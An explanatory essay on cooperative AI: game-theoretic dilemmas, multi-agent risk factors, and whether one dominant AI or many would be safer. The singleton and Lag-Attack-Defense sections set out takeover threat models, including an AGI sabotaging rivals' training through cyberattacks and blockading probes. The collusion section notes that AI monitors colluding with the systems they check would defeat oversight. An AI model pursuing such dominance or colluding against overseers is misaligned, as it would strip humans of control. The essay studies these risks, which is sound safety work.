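# How interaction among AI systems and humans could shape the long-run future of civilisation

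## The claim and the concepts it uses

Cooperative AI is a young field that studies cooperation problems involving AI systems. These problems can arise between AI systems, between AI systems and people, or between people who act through AI systems. The field draws on game theory, economics and international relations. Much of it concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act on the world with some independence. Some of its researchers claim that the fate of civilisation may depend on how powerful agents deal with one another and with humans, so making each AI system safe on its own may not be enough.

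Most AI safety research studies one system at a time. Its usual goal is intent alignment, which means that a system tries to do what its user or overseer wants. Even if every powerful system were aligned in this sense, the people, companies and states they serve would still want different things. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) therefore concludes that aligning agents with different actors does not prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge. For example, if two states are hostile to each other, agents that obey them will continue the hostility, perhaps more competently.

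Stated this way, the claim is modest and hard to deny. The more ambitious part concerns scale, and an early statement of it is *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk. Transformative AI means AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Clifton worries about cooperation failure, an outcome that is worse for everyone involved than another they could have reached. Examples include wars and long-running rivalries that waste resources. Clifton also includes coercion. A successful threat benefits the threatener, but carrying out a threat takes effort and sometimes provokes retaliation, so both sides would have done better under some other arrangement.

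Failed bargains could matter for the long-run future because of the size of the losses. Two nuclear powers that fail to agree can do far more damage than two villages can. Clifton suggests in the agenda that these losses may grow massively with the capabilities of the parties. He presents this as a possibility, without deriving it, and whether it holds depends on which stakes grow. The same failures can occur without a rogue machine, among people who use narrow but powerful AI tools.

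Großmann (2026) states the claim more sharply in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, arguing that alignment does not compose. A guarantee about each system does not carry over to a group of systems, and a guarantee about the group does not carry over once the group meets human institutions and changing incentives. Großmann supports this with experiments in which groups of safety-trained models behaved worse than single ones, but concedes that none of the experiments established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. They therefore show that present-day safety training fails to carry over to groups, but not that perfect alignment would also fail to.

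In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) reach the same conclusion by starting from a mixed population. They imagine a hundred fishing boats whose captains hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and ten carry on and come home with a full catch. Fewer captains may heed the warning on the next trip because ignoring it was rewarded, even though the ninety did nothing wrong. This example depends on some captains behaving badly, whereas Großmann's argument would apply even if none did. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues, as Großmann does, that an individual may meet its specification perfectly and still take part in harmful collective dynamics. It treats this as a reason to make cooperation an aim of its own.

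Großmann argues that small changes in a complex society can cross thresholds nobody foresaw, so one cannot sort the catastrophic effects from the rest in advance. This is a reply to the objection that alignment was only meant to prevent catastrophes, and that clogged markets and lost whales are ordinary troubles. The argument shows why it would be rash to rule out very large harms, but it gives little reason to expect them. Another objection is that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects always pass through people and institutions. Großmann accepts the description but points out that the institutions themselves change in response to new capabilities and incentives. Much of the disagreement about the long run is about how well these institutions would keep functioning.

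All this assumes a multipolar world, in which several actors hold decisive power, rather than a unipolar one, in which a single actor does. Clifton grants that a unipolar outcome looks safer at first sight, at least after the dominant actor has won, but doubts that the comparison is so simple.

### How AI agents differ from human ones

People use contracts, courts and reputations to manage cooperation problems. Clifton expects machine agents to change these problems because they may make more credible commitments than humans can, model one another better, and modify themselves or build successors.

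An AI agent is software, so whoever holds the files can copy it. Hammond and colleagues note that developers can spread the vast cost of training over millions of instances. A thousand copies in similar situations are likely to make the same error of judgement together, whereas a human error is usually one person's. Agents also act faster than people can follow, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that current institutions rest on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough.

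A counterpart could in principle check an AI agent's promise before relying on it, by reading the agent's code or running a simulation of it. Human negotiators cannot inspect each other this way. An agent that can rewrite itself might even remove its own ability to break its word. This would make both peace treaties and blackmail threats more credible. It is still some way off, and Hammond and colleagues describe many of the results on such commitments as still very much theoretical.

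AI agents lack much of what keeps human dealings honest. Anthropic observes that operators can fork or repurpose an agent at will, and that an agent enters a market with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. The company concludes that coordination does not naturally follow from greater intelligence or from the alignment of individuals.

### Three games

Game theory makes "worse for everyone" precise. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and no party worse off. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Players in a Nash equilibrium can miss out on a Pareto improvement because none of them can reach it alone.

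A social dilemma is a game in which all gain if all cooperate, yet each may have reason not to. In the simplest version two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and four numbers describe what they can get:

- R, the reward, goes to each player if both cooperate.
- T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects.
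- P, the punishment, goes to each player if both defect.

Clifton, following earlier work by Macy and Flache, counts such a game as a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S, or both. The condition 2R > T + S rules out games in which the players would do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by both cooperating. Greed is T − R, the gain from cheating a cooperator, and fear is P − S, the loss from being the only one to cooperate. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* uses a slightly different definition that requires neither greed nor fear, so it also includes a "harmony game", in which cooperation is each player's best choice.

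Three games satisfy all of Clifton's conditions and fail in different ways.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Nash equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Both defect |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | One defects and the other cooperates |

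In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose opponent cooperates scores 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the opponent defects, the player scores 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives the higher score either way, so both players defect and score 1 each, although they could have scored 3 each by cooperating. In an arms race, the classic application, both states arm because neither wants to disarm alone, though both would prefer mutual disarmament. Neither outcome results from a mistake, and cleverer players would make the same choices.

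Intent alignment does not help here either. If each player is an AI agent that perfectly serves a user who cares only about their own payoff, both agents defect and each user gets 1. Changing the agents' goals would help. If each agent counted both users' payoffs equally, mutual cooperation would be worth 3 + 3 = 6 to it, one-sided defection 5 + 0 = 5, and mutual defection 1 + 1 = 2. Each agent would then do better by cooperating, whatever the other did.

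The strength of the general claim depends on what "alignment" means. Agents can end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma if each is aligned with a different user, but not if all are aligned with a single shared set of values. Großmann doubts that such a set exists, since human values differ between groups, conflict, and change over time, partly under the influence of AI. The claim is less worrying if developers could agree on a fair common standard and would build it into every powerful system.

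In the Stag Hunt, greed gives players no reason to defect, because a player whose partner cooperates gets 3 by cooperating and only 2 by defecting. But defecting is still the best response to a partner who defects, so the outcome depends on what each player expects the other to do. If q is the probability that the partner cooperates, cooperating yields 3q on average and defecting yields 2q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + q, so cooperating is better only when q exceeds one half. Two AI companies would be in this position if each would prefer to delay a risky system provided the other did too. Shared values do not fully solve the problem. If both players count both payoffs, joint cooperation is worth 6 and every other outcome is worth 2, so a player who expects defection gains nothing by cooperating.

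Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other. Swerving counts as cooperating, and if neither driver swerves, they crash. Each driver wants to drive on while the other swerves, and the game has two equilibria of that kind, one favouring each driver. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both choose at random. If the other driver swerves with probability q, swerving brings an average payoff of 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q, and driving on brings 4q + 0(1 − q) = 4q. A driver will randomise only if the two options are equally good, which happens when q = 1/2. Each driver therefore swerves half the time, and they crash in 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of plays. The average payoff is 2 each, against 3 if both always swerved.

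The same arithmetic gives a rough test of Clifton's remark about size. If all four payoffs are multiplied by ten, the players crash just as often and lose ten times as much. If only the crash gets worse, from 0 to −8, the players become more careful. Each drives on one time in ten, so they crash in one play out of a hundred, and the average payoff rises from 2 to 2.8. Greater power to destroy therefore does not by itself raise expected losses among players who calculate well, but it makes a miscalculation more harmful. The average may also not reassure a civilisation, because a 1 per cent risk repeated a hundred times gives about a 63 per cent chance of at least one crash.

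The remedy depends on the game. Players in a Prisoner's Dilemma need an enforceable deal or different payoffs. In a Stag Hunt they may only need assurance that the other side will cooperate, and in Chicken they need a rule about who gives way. Binding commitments could make a deal enforceable in a Prisoner's Dilemma but make Chicken worse, because a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so each has a reason to do it first.

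Some decision theorists argue that an agent in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against its near-duplicate should cooperate, because the duplicate will probably make the same choice. But similarity alone does not guarantee cooperation. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that Anthropic ran with its own models, the agents all defected at the same time.

These games leave out most of what happens in a real negotiation. States facing a possible war hold private information, bargain over long periods and watch each other's preparations, and Clifton's discussion of why rational parties fight relies on richer models that include such features. AI systems may also follow a mix of heuristics learned in training that no payoff table captures. The games are best taken as proof that sensible agents can reach bad outcomes, and they don't establish how often this will happen.

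### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents share a goal.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Either convention works if everybody follows it. When paired in simulated traffic, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenarios, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The models were GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating, except where decisions take a split second or communication takes too many resources.

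In this taxonomy, conflict means any outcome among agents with partly different goals that leaves a Pareto improvement unused, so a lawsuit or an overfished lake counts as well as a war. For example, an AI assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. If everyone has such an assistant, restaurants fill up with bookings that will be cancelled and diners struggle to find a table, even though each assistant serves its user faithfully. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players.

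There is less reason to expect better AI to resolve the tension between each agent's goal and the common good, because more capable agents may pursue their own goals more effectively. They may also be better at finding compromises, monitoring agreements and mediating disputes. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge these benefits but note that the selfish incentives behind a conflict also encourage people to deploy AI to get ahead of their rivals.

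Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, usually secret and at somebody else's expense. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. A study by Assad and colleagues, cited by Hammond and colleagues, found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 9 per cent in markets with more than one station, and by 28 per cent in markets with exactly two. The evidence is indirect because it comes from prices, not the software itself, but it suggests that the programs learned to avoid undercutting each other. This could have happened without any developer intending it. Collusion could also undermine several proposed AI safeguards that rely on one AI system to check or challenge another, since they fail if the two cooperate against the overseer.

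Collusion also gives reason to doubt that more cooperation would make the future better. A deal may be a Pareto improvement for the agents who make it but a disaster for everyone else, who could include humans.

Behind these failures Hammond and colleagues identify seven risk factors:

- Information asymmetries: one party knows something that another does not, as the seller of a used car knows its faults. Even an honest seller may struggle to convince the buyer.
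- Network effects: a small change in some agents, or in who is connected to whom, alters the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training and competition between products favour agents with undesirable habits.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another fall into feedback loops. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both offered a biology textbook for $24 million.
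- Commitment and trust: parties miss out on mutual gains because they cannot make believable promises, or they use binding commitments to threaten.
- Emergent agency: a collection of harmless systems acquires abilities or goals that none of its members had.
- Multi-agent security: groups of agents create openings for attack that a single system does not have.

The list is not exhaustive, and its items overlap. For example, private information might start a dispute, a feedback loop might escalate it, and a lack of trust might prevent a settlement. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the taxonomy in February 2025, acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

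Agents have since begun to work together in large numbers, though in August 2026 Anthropic still described true multi-agent systems as in their infancy. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the company in which 1,000 agents reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They started with 47 lemmas from an earlier version of the proof that had taken a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days. Those agents shared one goal, but people can now also send their own agents to fill a joint food order or work in a team's chat channel. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated such everyday tasks and found that groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when everyone shared one.

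## One dominant AI system or many

If one actor held all decisive power, it would have no rival to fight or fail to reach a deal with. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gave this possibility its usual name, a singleton, which it defines as a world order in which a single decision-making body at the highest level can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

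Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than people at nearly everything) that nobody could thwart. It could contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. Bostrom also counts a world in which all advanced cultures come to share the same values, or in which everyone adopts a moral code because its followers favour one another. A singleton could therefore arise through cooperation as well as conquest. Several powerful AI systems that bound themselves to one unbreakable agreement would arguably form a singleton.

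All singletons can solve global coordination problems. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between states, a singleton could punish defection heavily enough to make cooperation each state's best choice. Bostrom thought a singleton could end arms races, which are costly even without a war, and prevent a rush to colonise space in which competitors use up resources they might have shared.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, would eventually form. Human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and regional alliances, and better surveillance could make it easier to govern the whole world. A catastrophe might also create support for a singleton, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. The historical trend is weak evidence, since the United Nations cannot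 overrule its strongest members and nothing guarantees that the trend will continue until a singleton forms. In Bostrom's other route, which has a simple mathematical model, a project gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to stop everyone else from catching up.

### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely it is that one system will become dominant if at least one artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. By AGI they mean a system with general abilities that plans strategically, seeks power and can improve itself. Their draft dates from 2023, and they appear not to have published a revised version.

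In their model the first AGI has a reason to disable potential rivals before they can interfere with its plans, and the second has a reason to prepare a defence. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place. The model has four parameters, all of them lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment a system comes into existence until it pursues its goals autonomously and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
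- Lag time (LT) is how much later the second system's takeoff begins.
- Attack time (AT) is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

If the clock starts when the first system's takeoff begins, that system can attack at time TT + AT. The second system starts later by LT, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The attack comes first if

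TT + AT < LT + TT + DT.

Takeoff time appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out, leaving AT < LT + DT. The first system's attack therefore succeeds if it takes less time than the second system's lag and defence combined. A slow takeoff does not help the second system, because it delays the attacker by the same amount. The second system can also lose even when defence is quicker than attack. If an attack takes ten days, a defence takes eight and the lag is three, the attack succeeds because it finishes a day before the defence is ready.

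The first system therefore wins if defence takes longer than attack, even with no lag, or if the lag alone is longer than the attack time. Someone who expects a lag of months, but attacks and defences that take days, might put 92 per cent on at least one of these conditions holding. For that person, the first system's chance of winning is at least 92 per cent, because it could also win some of the other 8 per cent of cases, where attack time is the longest of the three and the winner depends on the exact numbers.

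Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also work out two cases in which each duration follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). In both cases, the standard deviation is 3 for lag and 1 for defence. For attack, it is 1 in the first case and 3 in the second.

| Mean LT | Mean AT | Mean DT | Mean of LT + DT − AT | Its standard deviation | Probability of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | 57 | 3.3 | Nearly 1 |
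| 15 | 30 | 3 | −12 | 4.4 | About 0.003 |

The first system wins if LT + DT − AT is above zero. In the first case the mean is 60 + 3 − 6 = 57 and the standard deviation is √(3² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 3.3, so zero is about 17 standard deviations below the mean and a win is practically certain. In the second case the mean is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 and the standard deviation is √(3² + 3² + 1²) ≈ 4.4, so zero is about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean and the first system has about a 0.3 per cent chance of winning.

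These illustrative results are so extreme partly because the standard deviations are small. If the standard deviations for lag and attack time in the second case were 10 instead of 3, the chance of a single winner would rise to about 20 per cent. Nobody can estimate these durations precisely for systems that do not exist yet.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally expect both defence and the lag to take longer than attack. They base their view of defence on cybersecurity, where a defender has to find nearly every hole because an attacker needs only one. They add that the balance may shift towards defence as both sides invest more.

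Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think defence will probably be slower than attack, which affects what could keep several powers in existence. One of their proposals is to limit the resources available to AGIs, which can work if defence is faster than attack. Suppose attack time (AT) is 100, defence time (DT) is 50 and the lag (LT) is 51. The attacker wins because AT is less than LT + DT, which is 101. If scarcity lengthens attack and defence by half, AT becomes 150 and LT + DT only 126, so the defender survives. But if defence is slower than attack, DT alone exceeds AT, and lengthening both by the same proportion doesn't change that. Shortening the lag fails for the same reason. Faster defence would help, and they suggest giving defenders a head start, for example by having engineers find and repair a system's vulnerabilities before it is complete.

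### Changing the assumptions

The simple model has two systems that interact once. One must attack as soon as it can and the other must defend. Both know which of them is ahead, but neither knows what the other has chosen to do. An attack succeeds if no defence is ready and fails otherwise. The two systems cannot settle their differences by bargaining.

A more realistic leader would weigh the consequences before attacking. Let p be its estimate of the chance of success, and let V, F and N be the values it places on victory, on a failed attack and on not attacking. It attacks if pV + (1 − p)F > N. With V = 100, N = 40 and F = 30, it attacks whenever p is above 14 per cent. If failure would be a disaster, with F = −200, it attacks only when p is above 80 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect leaders to attack almost always unless failure carries a substantial penalty. They therefore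 recommend making failure worse for the attacker, for instance through trade that a failed attack would end. They also suggest designing AGIs to discount the distant future, so that sole control is worth little more to them than shared control.

Letting either system attack or defend changes little, because the system that is behind has a high risk of being attacked first. Uncertainty about which system is ahead matters more, because a system that may be second has a lower chance of winning and a greater need for defence, and so has less reason to attack.

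Having more rivals also discourages attack, because an attacker seeking sole control must defeat all of them. An attacker with an independent 90 per cent chance of defeating each of ten rivals would defeat all ten only about 35 per cent of the time. But if all ten ran the same vulnerable software, a single attack might defeat them all.

Takeoff matters again once the outcome depends on relative capability. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss an example from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, in which a project takes nine months to reach the point where progress speeds up and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, but its rival doesn't reach the speed-up point until month 15. Takeoff times may also differ between systems. If making a follower's system safe lengthens its takeoff by 20 days, that puts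 the follower at the same disadvantage as 20 more days of lag.

The assumption that bargaining fails rests on private information and promises that can't be trusted, which is how bargaining models usually explain war. If the leading power stood to gain enough from trade that it would keep its promises, several powers would be more likely to survive.

### Whether a lead grows

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) approaches the same question through growth. Millidge uses "monotheism" for a future under a singleton and "polytheism" for a long period in which many AIs hold roughly comparable power. To become a singleton, an AI needs a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival can stop it.

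In the usual account of how one AI system becomes dominant, it improves itself, uses its new abilities to improve itself further, and leaves everyone behind. Millidge argues that this requires its capability to double in much less time than its lead over its closest competitor. Early theorists imagined doublings within seconds or hours. But training a successor model commonly takes three to six months, so in a moderately close race the leader completes very few rounds of improvement. Returns also seem to diminish, since each further step in performance requires a multiple of the resources used for the last. Adding chips and power supplies takes months or years.

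The leader must then turn intelligence into power before its rivals catch up. Millidge considers sabotaging their training with cyberattacks the most obvious and fastest way to do this. Winning political influence or cornering the market for computing power would probably take too long. These estimates could be wrong if AI learned new skills continuously, as people do, without waiting for a new training run.

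Even without a sudden breakaway, a leading AI system might grow faster because it is bigger. Millidge compares this with the strategy game Civilization, where an early lead in land brings more cities, more science and more soldiers. Human players counter this advantage by forming coalitions against whoever is ahead, and a leader that could beat any one rival may lose to several. Millidge therefore expects a fairly stable oligopoly if nobody wins early, but calls the whole analysis highly speculative.

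The coalition argument depends on the weaker AIs cooperating. Each would prefer to leave opposing the leader to the others, and the leader could offer some of them separate deals. AIs that were bad at cooperating with one another might end up under a singleton for that reason alone.

An AI that failed to dominate its rivals on Earth could still take most of the reachable universe by stopping them from launching probes, because distant regions are probably easy to defend once settled. Millidge notes that the AI might have to keep up this blockade for thousands or even millions of years.

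### The size of the lag in late 2026

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough measure of how quickly others catch up with the leading companies. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average gap of about four months.

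The gap in hacking ability is more relevant to the Lag-Attack-Defense model, and it seems to be longer. Barry measured it for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held since.

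In the model, a three-month lag gives the leader plenty of time to attack. With LT at 93 days and DT at three, the follower survives only if an attack takes more than 96 days. On Millidge's account, the same lead seems narrow, enough for about one round of training. The disagreement is over how fast an AI could use a lead to strike decisively, and figures on lag cannot settle it.

The figures are also imperfect measures of how far the leader is ahead of its nearest rival. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer. But the nearest rival may be another closed developer that is much closer behind. Millidge adds that close competition today is not evidence against a singleton, because people who expect a singleton also predict a close race before it emerges.

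A developer that matched a rival's AI capability a few months later would not necessarily be as powerful. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent in China. A Chinese developer that matched an American model might still be able to run far fewer copies of it, and so need longer to prepare a defence.

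*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) also provides some evidence that attack can be faster than defence, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expected. It reports that an open-weight model could build attacks on the Firefox browser from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. However, breaking into a browser is very different from permanently disabling a rival superintelligence.

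A lead can help defenders too. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within five months an open-weight model had similarly strong abilities. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a longer lag can only hurt the follower, because the leader is hostile. Anthropic's lead gave others time to prepare because the company shared access to its model.

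### Which world would be safer

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* observes that most scenarios of rapid AI progress lean towards a single power, through either government control of the leading labs or a runaway AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that humanity should prefer several powers. Suppose each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with human values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome, but if many systems survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. People might then keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do.

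This argument relies on the law of large numbers, which makes the aligned share more predictable as the population grows. This helps only if a tenth is enough. With ten systems, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65 per cent, but the chance that at least three are is only 7 per cent. If humanity needed three in every ten systems to be aligned, a single system would offer better odds than ten, and a population of 100 would almost certainly have too few.

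The calculation also treats each system's alignment as independent of the others', but developers who train their systems in similar ways may well make the same mistake. In the extreme case, there is a 10 per cent chance that every system is aligned and a 90 per cent chance that none is, so many systems offer no more protection than one and add the danger of war. More varied training methods would make failures less correlated, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that variety also makes it harder to use one strategy to align all the systems.

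Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's preference for many systems also assumes that persistent war between AGIs is rare, since humanity could die as a bystander. Let a be the chance that a single dominant system is aligned, s the chance that humanity does well among many systems at peace, and w the chance of a ruinous war between them. Many systems are safer if s(1 − w) > a. With a = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the chance of war must be below 80 per cent; with a = 0.8 and s = 0.9, it must be below about 11 per cent. The case for a single dominant system is therefore much stronger if alignment is likely to succeed, and their preference for many systems depends heavily on their choice of 10 per cent for that chance.

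A single power would also end arms races and the competition that some researchers expect to erode good values, but only after it had won. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, it wins by attacking everyone else, and rivals who expected this would have reason to strike first or cut corners on safety.

The outcome would also depend on whose values the winner served. An AI that faithfully obeyed one company or government would be intent-aligned but could still be terrible for everyone else. Bostrom describes the danger as having all the eggs in one basket. When a state adopts a ruinous system, people can emigrate, competitors can overtake it, and better-run neighbours can inspire reform. None of this could happen under a bad singleton, which might last forever if its surveillance were good enough. A singleton could reduce the risk by keeping a variety of societies within it, but only if it were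 good to begin with.

Millidge's main argument for many AIs is that developers could learn from mistakes. Under a singleton, alignment has to work the first time. If researchers in 2015 had been required to align GPT-4 without having seen it or its precursors, they would almost certainly have failed, whereas a few years of trial and error with earlier systems produced methods that work reasonably well. In a world of many AIs, developers could replace a flawed system with a better one. A rogue AI need not be a catastrophe either, since it could be contained, much as societies contain criminals.

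That comparison holds only if defence is about as easy as attack and enough of the AIs are aligned, which means far more than one in ten. The first condition is also what allows several powers to survive in the Lag-Attack-Defense model. If attack is much easier than defence, a multipolar world is less likely to last and more dangerous while it does. This is a good reason to work on faster defence, whichever world one prefers on other grounds.

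Many measures that stop a misaligned AI from seizing power would also stop an aligned one from removing its misaligned rivals, which Millidge calls a paradox. Someone who expects a singleton to be bad has a reason to join a race they cannot win, because finishing a close second leaves the winner less time to achieve dominance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model has the same implication, but they are wary of acting on it because more AGI projects would make it harder for humanity to agree never to build such systems, or to detect and disable the dangerous ones.

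## Why capable AI systems might still fight each other

The Lag-Attack-Defense model assumes that rival AI systems cannot settle their differences by bargaining. This assumption needs justifying, because war destroys value. Both sides would have been better off agreeing to the war's outcome beforehand, without fighting, and AI systems capable of waging war should be able to see this.

Political scientists face the same puzzle about states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked how states could go to war when their leaders are rational and take its costs into account. He found that most of the usual explanations don't answer this question. For example, there is no world government to stop states from fighting, but that doesn't explain why they fail to agree on a deal both would prefer. Much of the research on conflict between AI systems builds on his answer.

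### The range of possible deals

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 10 in the fighting. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers any deal that gives it more than 50, and B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 30, so both prefer a deal to war if A's share is between 50 and 70.

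If p is A's chance of winning and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs of fighting (as fractions of the stakes), both sides should prefer a deal to war when A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of this range equals the total cost of the war, so higher costs leave more room for a deal. Unequal strength moves the range but doesn't change its width. If A's chance of winning were 85 per cent and each side's costs were 10 per cent of the stakes, the range would run from 75 to 95 per cent, and B would keep little but still more than it could expect from fighting.

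In the model, the two sides can divide the prize, but they may be unable to divide a throne or a holy site. Fearon thought this rarely matters, since they can compensate each other with money or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further, concluding that indivisible prizes cause war only when the parties can't bind themselves to accept the result of a lottery. In the example, a lottery that gives A the whole prize 60 per cent of the time is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so both prefer it to war, but the loser may still fight after the draw.

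That leaves private information and unreliable promises. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), a machine-learning paper, sorts failures of cooperation between self-interested agents into the same two groups.

### When each side knows something the other does not

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, are competing for a prize worth 100, and fighting would cost each of them 10. A believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, while B puts A's chance at 50 per cent. A expects 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from fighting, and B expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40. A therefore wants at least 70, but B will concede at most 60, so no deal satisfies both. This happens because their estimates differ by 30 percentage points, which is more than the combined cost of fighting, 20 per cent of the prize.

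Fully rational parties with the same information should agree on who would probably win a war, so Fearon traces disagreements about this to private information. The parties could share what they know, but that might weaken their position. Before war broke out between Russia and Japan in 1904, Russia's leaders thought they could almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about both armies. But Russia would have had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained its war plan, the plan might have stopped working.

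War can also happen when both sides agree on who would probably win. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100 and both accept that A would win a war 60 per cent of the time, but A does not know how much B would lose by fighting. A tough B would lose 10 and would concede up to 70 to avoid war, whereas a weak B would lose 30 and would concede up to 90. Either would accept a demand for 70, but a tough B would fight if A demanded 90, leaving A with an expected 50 after its own war losses of 10. If A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B is weak, it expects 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 from demanding 90. That is more than the 70 it could get for certain, so it demands 90 and accepts a 40 per cent risk of war.

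B could say that it is tough, but a weak B would say the same. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already dismissed such warnings as "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a tough party may have to do something a weak one would not dare to, such as mobilise its army, and this can itself bring war closer.

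AI developers could face the same difficulty. A company or state may have unreleased models whose abilities its rivals can only guess at, and it may have reasons to exaggerate or hide those abilities. This would make war possible but not certain. As Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and chance partly determines whether a given dispute ends in war.

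### When a growing power cannot keep its promises

Two sides with no secrets from each other may still fight if one of them is growing stronger. Suppose A and B dispute 100 units now and another 300 later. B's chance of winning a war is 50 per cent now but will fall to 10 per cent. Each side would lose 10 units by fighting, and the winner would take everything from then on.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 400 − 10 = 190. A can give B at most the first 100 now. Later, A need only offer B what B could then get by fighting, which is 0.1 × 300 − 10 = 20. The best credible peace is therefore worth 100 + 20 = 120 to B, so B attacks.

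Both sides would prefer to split the 400 evenly, because each would get 200 instead of the 190 it expects from war. A would have to give B the first 100 and then another 100 of the later 300, keeping 200. But by then A could get 0.9 × 300 − 10 = 260 by fighting, so B has no reason to believe A's promise to share, even though A would commit to it today if it could.

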